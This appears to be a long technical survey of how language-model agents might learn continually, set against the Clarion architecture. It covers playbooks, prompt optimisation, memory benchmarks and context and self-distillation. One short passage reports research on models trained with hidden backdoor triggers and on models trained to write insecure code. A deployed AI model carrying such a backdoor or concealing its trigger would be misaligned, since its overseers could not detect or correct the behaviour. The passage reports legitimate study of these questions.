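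The third premise is plainly true in a weak sense. Developers already train language models by reinforcement learning, and backpropagation works on any network of this kind. But RER normally uses Q-values to decide whether an action succeeded, and a language model ordinarily produces next-token probabilities instead. A probability of 0.9 for "go to the kitchen" is not an estimate of how much reward the trip will bring. The walk to the kitchen earns nothing immediately, so Clarion needs some other way to tell that it was a good step. Sun suggests that the metacognitive subsystem, or a language model trained as an evaluator, could supply rewards at every step, though the extracted rules would then be only as good as the evaluator's judgement.

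Prompting the model to write the rules avoids this calculation but makes it unclear where the rules come from. A language model can produce the rule "look for knives in the kitchen" before it has ever searched a house. If it produces the same rule after a hundred searches, the rule may still come from its original training rather than from those searches.

The fourth premise relies on a comparison with the original Clarion, whose network updates its weights after every action and uses the new ones for the next decision. A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed. Sun gives catastrophic forgetting as one reason to replace the small networks, but language models also learn by backpropagation, and further training can make them forget too.

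This premise is in tension with Sun's argument that explicit guidance is quicker than repeated tuning, which is a reason to leave the model's weights unchanged. A language model needs repeated tuning to learn continuously, so it would lose the time saved. An agent could use explicit guidance first and tune the model later, but then the bottom level would no longer be learning in real time.

### What would have to be shown

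Each form of learning needs its own test that can distinguish a change in the model's weights from the effect of text in its context.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up learning works | Ask for rules before and after practice, and try both sets on new cases | The later rules are no better |
| Top-down learning works | Train the model on a rule it did not know, then remove the rule from its context | The model no longer follows the rule |
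| Reinforcement learning works on the agent's own experience | Reward the agent's actions, then test it without its notes | Performance falls back to where it started |
| Learning is continuous and happens in real time | Update the weights during a long series of changing tasks, while the agent is in use | The updates come too late to help, earlier abilities decline, or a model with fixed weights and the same notes does as well |

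Suppose the agent takes 12 steps to find a knife on its first visit to the house and 3 on its second. Its weights may have changed, or it may have read a note that says where the knife was. If someone clears its notes and it takes 12 steps again, its weights hold nothing useful about the house, but if it takes 4, they do. If the owner then moves the knives to another drawer, an agent that learns continuously should soon go to the new drawer and still remember where the plates are.

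The comparison with fixed weights matters because much of the improvement in Sun's example could come from text. When an attempt fails, the metacognitive subsystem prompts a language model to write down what went right and wrong, and the agent reads this reflection before it tries again. The agent could therefore improve with each attempt even if its weights stayed fixed.

The first three tests could succeed and the fourth still fail. A laboratory could establish the third premise by training a model for several days on stored episodes, showing that it had absorbed a set of rules, and extracting new ones from it. Continuous learning also requires these processes to work together at the pace of the task. Each change to the weights can make an extracted rule out of date, so Clarion would have to keep testing its rules against the changing model.

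### What researchers have built

*Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture* (Killian and Sun, ICCM 2025) reports a first attempt at bottom-up learning. The bottom level uses Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. A small network uses these numbers to predict whether the writer of an essay scores high or low on openness to experience, one of the five commonly measured personality traits. The essays come from a collection of 2,467 in which people wrote down their thoughts as they occurred.

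After training the network, the researchers froze its weights. For each essay that it classified correctly, they hid between two and five consecutive words at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became:

loss difference = loss with the words hidden − loss with the full essay

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. If hiding a phrase lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51, a difference of 0.29. The phrases with the largest differences become rules, for example that a certain four-word sequence indicates high openness. A rule applies to any essay that contains a sufficiently similar phrase. The program deletes rules with low success rates and can widen a rule by ignoring one of its words.

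In the best of the paper's three examples, adding the rules raised correct predictions from 311 to 315 out of 494, which is weak evidence of an improvement. If the rules changed only four predictions, all for the better, chance alone would produce a gain at least that large one time in 16. If they changed 20, with 12 for the better and 8 for the worse, it would do so about one time in four. The researchers also chose the examples from cases where the rules helped. They describe the experiments as ongoing and the results as preliminary, but argue that the rules are useful anyway because they help explain the network's predictions. Widening the rules in one example made such explanations available for 47 per cent of essays, compared with 17 and 22 per cent in the other two examples, where the rules were not widened.

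The work is relevant only to bottom-up learning. Killian and Sun state that the model does no online learning and no top-down learning, and that Sentence-BERT "is not an LLM". The network is also given the correct answer for every training essay, whereas RER was designed to learn from rewards. Killian and Sun planned to use larger models next, such as Llama and Qwen. Sun's list of major journal papers includes no papers on language models published after 2025.

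Other researchers have used language models to write the top level. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules for Soar from a plain-language description of a problem. Soar runs the rules immediately, a second language model recommends changes based on the record of the run, and the first model revises the rules. The system stores the best rules for both models to use. They tested the system on the water-jug problem, in which the solver has to measure out, say, 1 litre with a 5-litre and a 3-litre jug.

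The system produced working rules more than 86 per cent of the time. It also found new rules of thumb that cut the average solution to 1.98 times the minimum number of decision cycles, about a thousandth of what the baseline methods needed. Some smaller language models did better than larger ones with this system. Yuan and colleagues thus showed that a language model can improve explicit rules by trying them out, at least on one well-known puzzle. In Clarion's terms, this is closest to independent rule learning, since the model proposes and tests rules instead of extracting them from a practised skill. The lessons accumulate in the rules and the store, and the language models' weights do not change.

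Older models were worse at writing rules for a cognitive architecture. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT translate a simple counting program between the two architectures. About 70 per cent of the first drafts contained syntax errors, and people had to guide the corrections. The study used versions 3.5 and 4o, which are well behind current models, so the error rate is weak evidence of what is possible now.

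*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (July 2026) compares ten cognitive architectures with eight general frameworks for running language-model agents and 42 more specialised systems. The authors grade how fully a modern system implements each older mechanism, from D0, where it merely resembles the mechanism, to D4, where experience changes the system's future choices. They conclude that agents now use many of the older architectures' mechanisms, often reinvented, and that the largest gaps are in the connections between mechanisms. None of the five gaps they list is the exchange between rules and practised skills that distinguishes Clarion.

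The reason may be a system called SCALAR, which gets a D4 because its symbolic knowledge and its learned policy (its way of choosing actions) update each other. According to the review, SCALAR still cannot transfer its abilities to other domains, judge reliably when to use them, or fall back dependably on explicit planning. The grades also record the best case the review found, not a typical one, and no second person had checked them independently. Even so, SCALAR is evidence that learning in both directions can work in a modern agent. It is weaker evidence for Sun's proposal, because a learned policy need not be a language model. An agent that only stores text, such as a playbook of lessons, does not qualify for a D4 unless the text changes how the agent chooses.

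## Language-model agents that write rules from their own experience

An agent built on a language model can get a rule from experience in two ways. It can read a record of its attempts and write down a lesson, or it can state a regularity that training has put into its weights. Both resemble bottom-up learning in that practice comes before the rule. But the first normally leaves the weights unchanged, so practice gives the agent no new implicit knowledge to put into words.

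### Keeping a playbook

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, introduced a method called ACE for building a playbook, a stored text of lessons that an agent writes from experience and reads before later tasks. One language model plays three roles, which they call the Generator, the Reflector and the Curator. For each task:

1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context, and marks which entries helped and which misled it.
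2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt, along with any error messages or correct answers, and draws lessons from it.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into short entries.
4. An ordinary program adds the new entries and updates the old ones.

An entry might say that an address book returns only 20 names at a time, so the agent should keep requesting pages until it gets an empty one. Each entry has two counters that record how often the model has marked it helpful and how often harmful. The program also compares the meanings of entries and removes near-duplicates.

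Zhang and colleagues tried an earlier, simpler system in which the model rewrites the whole playbook after every task. At one point the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next rewrite the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent reached with no notes. ACE avoids such losses by changing one entry at a time.

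The main test was AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent writes code to operate everyday apps such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 per cent without a playbook. With a playbook written from training tasks, it averaged 59.4 per cent when the Reflector was given the correct answers and 57.2 per cent when the Reflector was given only the results of running the code. The researchers also had the agent learn during the test, updating the playbook after attempting each task. It then averaged 56.1 per cent starting from an empty playbook and 59.5 per cent starting from one prepared on the training tasks.

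These gains depend on reliable feedback. When the agent labelled items in financial reports and learned during the test without seeing correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading lessons.

### Revising a prompt and testing it

ACE adds a lesson without first checking that it improves performance. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, makes that check at every step. It starts with a pool that contains one prompt, then repeats this cycle:

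1. Choose a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. Show a language model the prompt, the record of the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, and have it rewrite the prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the score has not improved.
4. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on a separate set of validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation tasks. But it doesn't always choose that prompt for the next revision, because a prompt with a lower average may contain a lesson that the leader lacks. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these scores:

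| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Prompt C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.53 |

A is best on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA revises A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third. It never revises C, which is worse than B on every task. GEPA can also merge two prompts that contain different lessons.

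Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights. Across six tasks, GEPA did better by 6 per cent on average and by up to 20 per cent, with as little as a thirty-fifth of the attempts. The comparison used a small model (8 billion weights) and gave GRPO 24,000 attempts. The result shows that learning through text can be faster when experience is limited, but not that GEPA would still be ahead after much longer training.

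### How the two methods compare with RER

Clarion's rule extraction and refinement also forms rules after an action and revises them based on results. The methods differ mainly in how much evidence they require.

| | RER | ACE | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of success | Reward and Q-values | A language model's reading of the attempt and any feedback | Scores on a batch of tasks |
| Form of a new rule | The exact state and the action taken | An entry in the model's own words | A rewritten prompt |
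| Widening or narrowing | One value at a time, based on counts of successes and failures | Corrections that the Reflector suggests | Any rewrite that raises the score |
| Removing a bad rule | Deletion when its record is poor enough | Counters for harm, and removal of duplicates | A later rewrite may leave it out |

Unlike RER, a language model can write a general lesson after a single attempt, because its training already covered email and payments. This is much faster when the lesson is right. But if a payment fails once because a server is busy, the Reflector might write a rule that the agent must always log in again before paying. RER would need a record of successes and failures before it extended any rule that far.

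Bad entries can also stay in a playbook for a long time. Clarion would probably narrow or delete a rule with 3 successes and 9 failures. ACE keeps similar counts, but they record a model's opinions rather than measured results. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) capped the playbook at 100 entries during training because, it reports, ACE's released code only added entries and did not prune them effectively.

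ReasoningBank, a related method from Google Research, draws lessons from failures as well as successes, whereas RER forms new rules only from successes. The agent itself judges whether it succeeded. The system simply appends new lessons, and *ReasoningBank* leaves better ways of consolidating them to later work.

GEPA applies a stricter test, but to the prompt as a whole. If a rewrite adds one useful sentence and one false one, the score may still rise, and GEPA will keep both. The rewrite may also break something that used to work. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) found that gains from successive rounds of optimisation added up only when the optimiser checked for such regressions. Wang's report comes from RELAI, which makes a competing method, so its comparisons need independent confirmation.

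RER extracts rules from the actions of a network that improves with practice. In ACE and GEPA the weights stay fixed, so the agent's behaviour improves only through the text it reads. A playbook can record know-how from the model's original training, such as a trick it used without being told, but not skills that the weights gained through the agent's own practice. In Clarion's terms, both methods are closer to independent rule learning than to RER.

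### Stating what training put into the weights

Language models can also state a regularity that they were never told. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained a model on separate examples, each giving the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code name. After training, the model could say that the unknown city was Paris without any of these examples in its context, and could use this fact to answer other questions about the city.

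In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the outcomes of individual coin flips, and the models could then report whether a coin was biased. Other models, trained only on a function's inputs and outputs, could define the function and work backwards from an output to an input. These abilities were unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

These experiments come much closer to extracting implicit knowledge than a playbook does. No single training example contained the answer, and the model could not look the examples up when it answered, so the regularity must have been in its weights. The model could first use the regularity to predict distances or coin flips, and then stated it explicitly. However, the researchers supplied the training examples; the model did not gather them by acting and receiving rewards. The experiments are therefore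 evidence that a model can make implicit knowledge explicit, but they do not test the practice that comes before this step in bottom-up learning.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, found that models can describe behaviour they have learned from examples. They trained a model to choose the riskier option in economic decisions, using examples that never described the choices as risky. When asked about itself, the model said it was inclined to take risks. A model trained to write code with security flaws said that its code was insecure.

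Some of the models had a backdoor, meaning they behaved unusually only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't output the trigger. They were like the typists who could not fill in a blank keyboard.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for more precise descriptions. They trained models to make choices about things like flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences. For example, a model might have to weight natural light three times as heavily as quiet surroundings. The models could report these preferences with some accuracy, and training them to do so improved their reports, including those about other kinds of decisions.

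Some of these feats may be simpler than they look. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in many cases training had in effect added one constant list of numbers to the model's internal activity, which pushes the model towards a general concept, such as risk, whatever the question. The same push would make it choose the riskier option and describe itself with words like "bold". In such a case, one change in the weights has produced both the behaviour and the description, without the model examining its behaviour and working out a rule.

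### Checking that a model follows the rule it states

A model's plausible description of itself may be a guess based on what it knows about people or other models. Random preferences are a good safeguard, because the model cannot use common sense to work out whether it cares more about light or quiet. Researchers can also train a second copy of the model on the opposite behaviour. If both copies describe themselves the same way, the description does not come from what they learned.

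When nobody knows the true rule, researchers can test the stated rule by using it to predict the model's choices in new cases. They need to choose the cases carefully. Suppose a model's stated rule is to choose the cheaper flat, but it actually chooses the smaller one. The smaller flat is usually cheaper, so the stated rule might predict 80 choices out of 100 correctly. Only the other 20 cases, where the smaller flat costs more, would show that the stated rule is false.

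A rule that predicts every choice may not be the rule that produces them. A stronger check would be to change the weights so that the choices change, then prompt the model to describe how it chooses again, without mentioning the change. If the description changes to match, it at least depends on the same knowledge as the behaviour. Earlier choices must also be kept out of the context, or the model could infer the rule by reading them, as an agent does when it writes a playbook.

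### When memory helps and when it gets in the way

Playbooks and similar memories are easier to test, because researchers can run the same agent with and without them. The result depends heavily on which tasks the agent is given. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of task sequence for coding, online research and language reasoning. In a compositional sequence, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, an early task might be to write a function that finds the working days in a month, and a later one to write a payroll program that needs that function. In a naive sequence, earlier work is not guaranteed to be useful later.

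The measure is transfer gain, which is how much earlier experience improves performance on later tasks. Shu and colleagues compared several memory designs, none of which changed the model's weights. They also built their own, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable. The table gives first-pass accuracy on the coding tasks for some of the designs. The results come from Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, an online collection of results. An agent without memory scored 44.8 per cent on both kinds of sequence, and the figures in brackets are differences from that score.

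| Memory design | What it stores | Compositional | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemProbe | Filtered interactions, insights and skills | 66.7 (+21.9) | 43.1 (−1.7) |
| ExpRAG | Past attempts, which it looks up by similarity | 62.5 (+17.7) | 39.6 (−5.2) |
| Mem0 | Short memories extracted from each step | 43.8 (−1.0) | 43.8 (−1.0) |
| AWM | Procedures from past tasks | 39.6 (−5.2) | 44.5 (−0.3) |

On the naive sequences, every memory design in the collection did a little worse than no memory. The best and worst designs were less than 10 points apart, compared with 27 on the compositional sequences. A researcher who tested only on unrelated tasks could easily conclude that the choice of memory hardly matters.

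The trade-off is between plasticity, here the ability to gain from new experience, and stable reuse, the ability to use old experience without interference from irrelevant parts of it. ExpRAG gained a lot when past attempts were relevant and lost several points when they were not. Mem0 barely changed the agent's accuracy in either case. MemProbe did best on the compositional sequence and lost only a little on the naive one, which may be due to its filtering. A second pass through the coding tasks did not raise the top score; the best second-pass result listed for Shu and colleagues is 64.6 per cent.

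### Current scores on Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover something about a particular environment that they could not have learned in training. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. Prices, for instance, are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

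The researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset after every question. They then calculate

gain = (reward with experience − reward with resets) / (maximum reward − reward with resets)

If an agent saves 20 per cent of its queries when it starts afresh each time and 40 per cent when it keeps its experience, the gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. The highest average gain across the six tasks on the public leaderboard is also about 25 per cent. The table shows results from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* for GPT-5.4 with different kinds of memory. Reward is relative to GPT-5.4 with resets.

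| Memory | Reward | Gain | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record kept in the context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18 |
| Mem0 | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18 |
| Notepad that the model edits | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14 |
| ACE playbook | 0.066 | 0.077 | $63 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record in its context earned the highest reward on the leaderboard, 0.196, and its gain of 0.241 equalled that of the coding agent Claude Code. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than dedicated memory systems. This holds for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the full record and gained less than half as much. It is less clear for Mem0, whose gain with GPT-5.4 was as large as that of the full record.

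When the agents failed, it was often because they did not combine evidence. In a sales-forecasting task, one agent predicted too high, then too low, and then went back to its first number instead of trying something in between. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa suggested that an agent with written notes may have become confident in them and find them harder to revise. Another possible reason is that a full record keeps details that turn out to matter later, which a summary omits if its writer did not recognise their importance.

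All 12 systems on the leaderboard use models that are now well behind the best. Snorkel AI reports that Anthropic used the benchmark at the release of its newer Fable model to show that Fable learned better than systems based on Opus or Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Fable to distil general rules and manage its own memory. However, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tested eleven variants of frontier models in October, still found continual learning a key challenge for the software that runs such agents. *ContinualSkillBench*, by contrast, found that working through 100 connected tasks in order generally improved performance, though the size of the improvement varied greatly by model and subject.

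### Whether stored text can replace changes to the weights

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, argued in June 2025 that written notes can't replace learning through practice. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake, writing notes on what went wrong, and handing the notes to the next student. He argued that no set of notes would let someone play well without practice. Patel had also seen a coding agent undo an improvement they had worked out together, because a summary of their session left out the reason for it.

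Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made a broader objection in an interview with Patel that September. In his view, language models learn to imitate what people have written, while an intelligent agent should learn throughout its life from the results of its own actions. The world is too big to teach the agent everything in advance, so it has to learn the details of its own situation as it goes. Such an agent would not need a separate training phase.

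Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to this argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He thought that learning on the job in Patel's sense might prove unnecessary, because models generalise widely from their training and can also learn within a long context. A context of a million tokens holds as much as a person might read in days or weeks. He said that making contexts even longer was a matter of engineering.

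Some results since then support Amodei. Anthropic reports that giving Fable 5 files for notes improved its play at the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it had for Opus 4.8. The benefit of notes therefore depends partly on the model that uses them, and a poor result for one generation may not hold for the next. Long playbooks may also cost less than their length suggests. When Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with stored prompts, the provider reused 91.8 per cent of the input from earlier requests, which cut input costs by 82.6 per cent.

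Asawa agrees with Patel about the long run. He expects another year or two of easy progress from better contexts and memories, but thinks that learning by changing the weights can ultimately achieve more and will be more stable. He would retrain models from scratch so that they learn how to learn before they take in most of their knowledge. But he concedes that few existing methods for changing the weights can handle realistic tasks yet.

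Much of the dispute is about skills that nobody can fully describe. A playbook contains explicit knowledge, and the typists could not have written down what they knew about the keyboard. But a context can also hold raw examples, and a model may pick up a pattern from them without anyone stating it. Patel's saxophone students had only written notes, whereas a model with a long context could reread every attempt. It is less clear whether the model could still learn well from thousands of attempts, because the longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench has only 120 problems.

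A direct comparison would give two copies of a model the same experience and then test both on skills that are hard to describe. One copy would get the experience as text in its context, and the other would be trained on it. Continual Learning Bench allows any method of learning, so researchers could use it for this comparison, but Asawa and colleagues' first evaluation included no system that changes its weights.

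## Training instructions and facts into a model's weights

A playbook affects an agent only while the agent can read it. To assimilate an instruction, a language model would have to keep following it once it was no longer in the context. Since 2021, researchers have known how to train a model to do this, at least in part.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced a method called context distillation. The researchers had written a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They trained a language model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it had made with it. On many of their tests the trained model did about as well as the prompted one, although people who compared the two preferred the prompted one about 53 per cent of the time.

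In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) compared the process to typing a friend's phone number, which takes conscious recall at first and later becomes a habit. They tested it with written instructions for ten language tasks. A model that could read the instructions and a few examples scored 43.4 on a measure of how closely its answers matched the correct ones. Without them, it scored 9.0 before context distillation and 34.7 after, so the training preserved about three quarters of the benefit.

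A model can also learn to apply a rule in the wrong circumstances. Snell and colleagues trained a model to link code numbers to four tasks, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number came with only one kind of text, the model relied partly on the text instead of the number to choose the task. Given the wrong number, it still did the task that usually went with the text, and got 61 per cent of the answers right for that task. Mixing all four kinds of text under every number cut this to 16 per cent.

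### Fine-tuning on examples of the rule

The simplest way to train a rule into a model is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the model's original training on a small set of chosen examples:

1. Write questions to which the rule applies, and answers that obey it.
2. Run the model on a question and the first part of its answer, and note the probability it gives to the correct next token.
3. Adjust the weights by backpropagation to raise that probability, and repeat for every token of every answer.

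The loss is cross-entropy, as in Killian and Sun's work on essays. It is 1.61 for a token with a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 for one with a probability of 0.9.

Training a model on the text of the rule has a different effect. The 2021 paper gives the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With this list in its context, a model predicts 64 next, but training on the list does not make the model start its next text with 64. Training on the sentence "Always answer in French" makes a model more likely to produce that sentence, but the model may still answer in English.

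A mixture of instructions and examples can overcome this. In one experiment in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the researchers trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 instructions, each of which gave a question and the answer to use. For 1,000 of them, the training text also included the question followed by the answer, as an example of obeying the instruction. The other 100 had no such examples. When the researchers asked those 100 questions with no instructions in the context, the models gave the prescribed answer more than 80 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that a model can turn a written rule into behaviour.

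### Self-distillation

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write the answers. In self-distillation, the model supplies the training signal itself. The same model plays two parts: the "teacher" has the rule in its context and the "student" does not. In the recent versions, training works like this:

1. The student answers a question without the rule.
2. The teacher goes through the student's answer with the rule in context, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
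3. Backpropagation adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Researchers call this "on-policy" training because the student practises on its own answers. In older versions, the teacher writes the answers, so the student gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. From teacher T to student S, it is

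D(T‖S) = Σ T(v) × ln[T(v)/S(v)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. If the teacher follows the rule with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.2, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.15

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Swapping T and S gives the divergence from student to teacher, or reverse divergence, which is 1.36 nats here. Both divergences fall to zero as the student comes to match the teacher.

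| Student's probability of following the rule | Teacher to student | Student to teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) called their version self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The teacher's context contains a worked answer to the question and a request that the teacher answer in its own words. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, a model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42 per cent of the time by itself and every time with a worked answer in its context, so the model could be a good teacher for itself when given such an answer.

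After training, the researchers tested the models on new questions with no worked answers:

| Task | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 |
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 |

SDFT needs a model that learns well from its context. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better. SDFT also took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. The student sometimes picked up the teacher's habits, such as beginning answers with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text.

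Worked answers are examples rather than rules. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, came closer to top-down learning by distilling lessons that a model had written about its own earlier attempts, much like the entries in a playbook. They distilled some sets of lessons without filtering them. In a filtered version, they first tested each set on validation problems and distilled only the most helpful one. The table gives the percentage the model got right in mathematics and two puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban.

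| Task | Lessons | Before training, without lessons | Before training, lessons in context | After training, without lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Unfiltered | 75.0 | 77.6 | 79.7 |
| Mathematics | Filtered | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake | Unfiltered | 6.3 | 20.2 | 26.5 |
| Frozen Lake | Filtered | 6.3 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban | Filtered | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 |

The trained model did better without the lessons than the original did with them, so practice seems to have done more than store the text. The game scores are imprecise because each comes from only 128 games.

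If a model has fully absorbed a text, putting the text back into its context should make no difference. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that restoring the text made the model worse in 8 of 14 configurations, often by changing correct answers to wrong ones. In others the text still helped, which suggests that the model had not absorbed all of it. A developer who trains a rule into a model therefore can't assume that also keeping the written rule in context is harmless, because the two copies can, in Clarion's terms, interfere.

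### Learning from feedback and hints

Reinforcement learning often gives language models too little reward to learn from. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, every attempt gets a reward of zero, and a method such as GRPO learns nothing from them. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which puts feedback in the teacher's context.

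In one example, a model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. Its function includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in context, the same model rescores its code and assigns a lower probability to the part that sets the end of the range. The update therefore concentrates on the mistake, whereas GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the failed attempt equally.

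The researchers tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming problems, using error messages and any successful attempt at the same problem as feedback. A model with 8 billion weights scored 27.9 per cent before training, 41.2 per cent after training with GRPO and 48.8 per cent after training with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When the feedback was limited to error messages, SDPO reached 39.9 per cent, so much of the gain came from seeing a correct solution. Smaller models gained less from SDPO, and one with 1.5 billion weights did worse with it than with GRPO.

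A hint can also help a model earn rewards that it would not earn alone:

1. Put the rule or hint in the context, and have the model attempt the task several times.
2. Reward the attempts, and keep only the successful ones.
3. Delete the hint from the record of each.
4. Train the model to produce the successful attempts without the hint.

Hübotter and colleagues tried a version of this as a baseline for SDPO. They had the model attempt the programming problems again with feedback in its context, then fine-tuned it on its successful attempts. The fine-tuned model reached 42.7 per cent, slightly better than GRPO but well below SDPO. Fine-tuning on whole successful attempts seems to teach a model less than correcting each token, at least when the feedback is accurate.

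### What happens to a false rule

If a rule is false, supervised fine-tuning still teaches it to the model, because all the training examples obey it. Self-distillation (SDFT) also teaches it, to the extent that the teacher follows it. *iSDFT* (2026) observes that SDFT treats the teacher's predictions as the complete solution, not just as an indication of how to improve. Neither method uses a reward, so both resemble direct imitation in Clarion. In a method closer to guided practice, the model attempts the task with a hint and only the successful attempts are kept. This can filter out a false rule.

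The filter may not remove a false rule in one pass. Suppose attempts succeed 10 per cent of the time when they follow the rule and 60 per cent when they ignore it. With the rule in its context, the model follows it in 90 of 100 attempts. Nine of those succeed, as do 6 of the 10 that ignore the rule. A model that learned to copy these 15 successes exactly would still follow the rule 60 per cent of the time.

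That is better than the 90 per cent it would reach by self-distillation, but worse than the 20 per cent it started with. If the model then practises without the rule in its context, 6 of its 60 rule-following attempts succeed, as do 24 of its other 40 attempts. Training on these 30 successes brings it back to 20 per cent, and another round brings it down to 4 per cent.

| Training | Follows the false rule | Succeeds at the task |
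|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| Self-distillation | 90% | 15% |
| Successes with the rule in context | 60% | 30% |
| Then one round without the rule | 20% | 50% |
| Then a second round without it | 4% | 58% |

If the rule stayed in the context while the model practised, every round would produce the same mixture of successes, and the model would stay at 60 per cent. Removing the rule therefore lets the model correct a bad rule as well as absorb a good one.

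This works only if the reward comes from the task and not from obeying the rule. SDPO only partly meets this condition. Tests on the code decide which attempts the teacher is shown as correct, but the student learns to imitate the teacher's response to the feedback, so a misleading comment could do harm. Ye and colleagues' filter checks lessons against measured results before training, but it scores sets of lessons rather than individual ones, so a false lesson can get through if the others in its set are useful.

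### Why skills transfer more easily than facts

The direction of the divergence makes little difference if the student already assigns the right token a reasonable probability, but it matters a great deal if that probability is near zero, as it usually is for a new fact. Several of the papers give one direction in their equations but use something else in practice.

| Method | Text in the teacher's context | Direction of the divergence |
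|---|---|---|
| Context distillation, 2021 | Fourteen conversations | Teacher to student |
| Snell and colleagues | Instructions, explanations and examples | Teacher to student |
| SDFT | A worked answer to each question | Student to teacher in the equation, teacher to student in practice |
| SDPO | Feedback on the attempt | Student to teacher in the equation, a symmetric measure (Jensen–Shannon) in practice |
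| Ye and colleagues | Lessons or a system prompt | Student to teacher |

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated skills from facts with an artificial arithmetic. The facts were tables that gave a random digit for every pair of digits, so a model could not infer one entry from the others. The student had learned 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, using each result in the next step. One teacher had learned five more tables. Another had learned no more tables than the student but could do branching calculations, which require holding one result while computing another. The teachers' extra knowledge was in their weights, not in their context.

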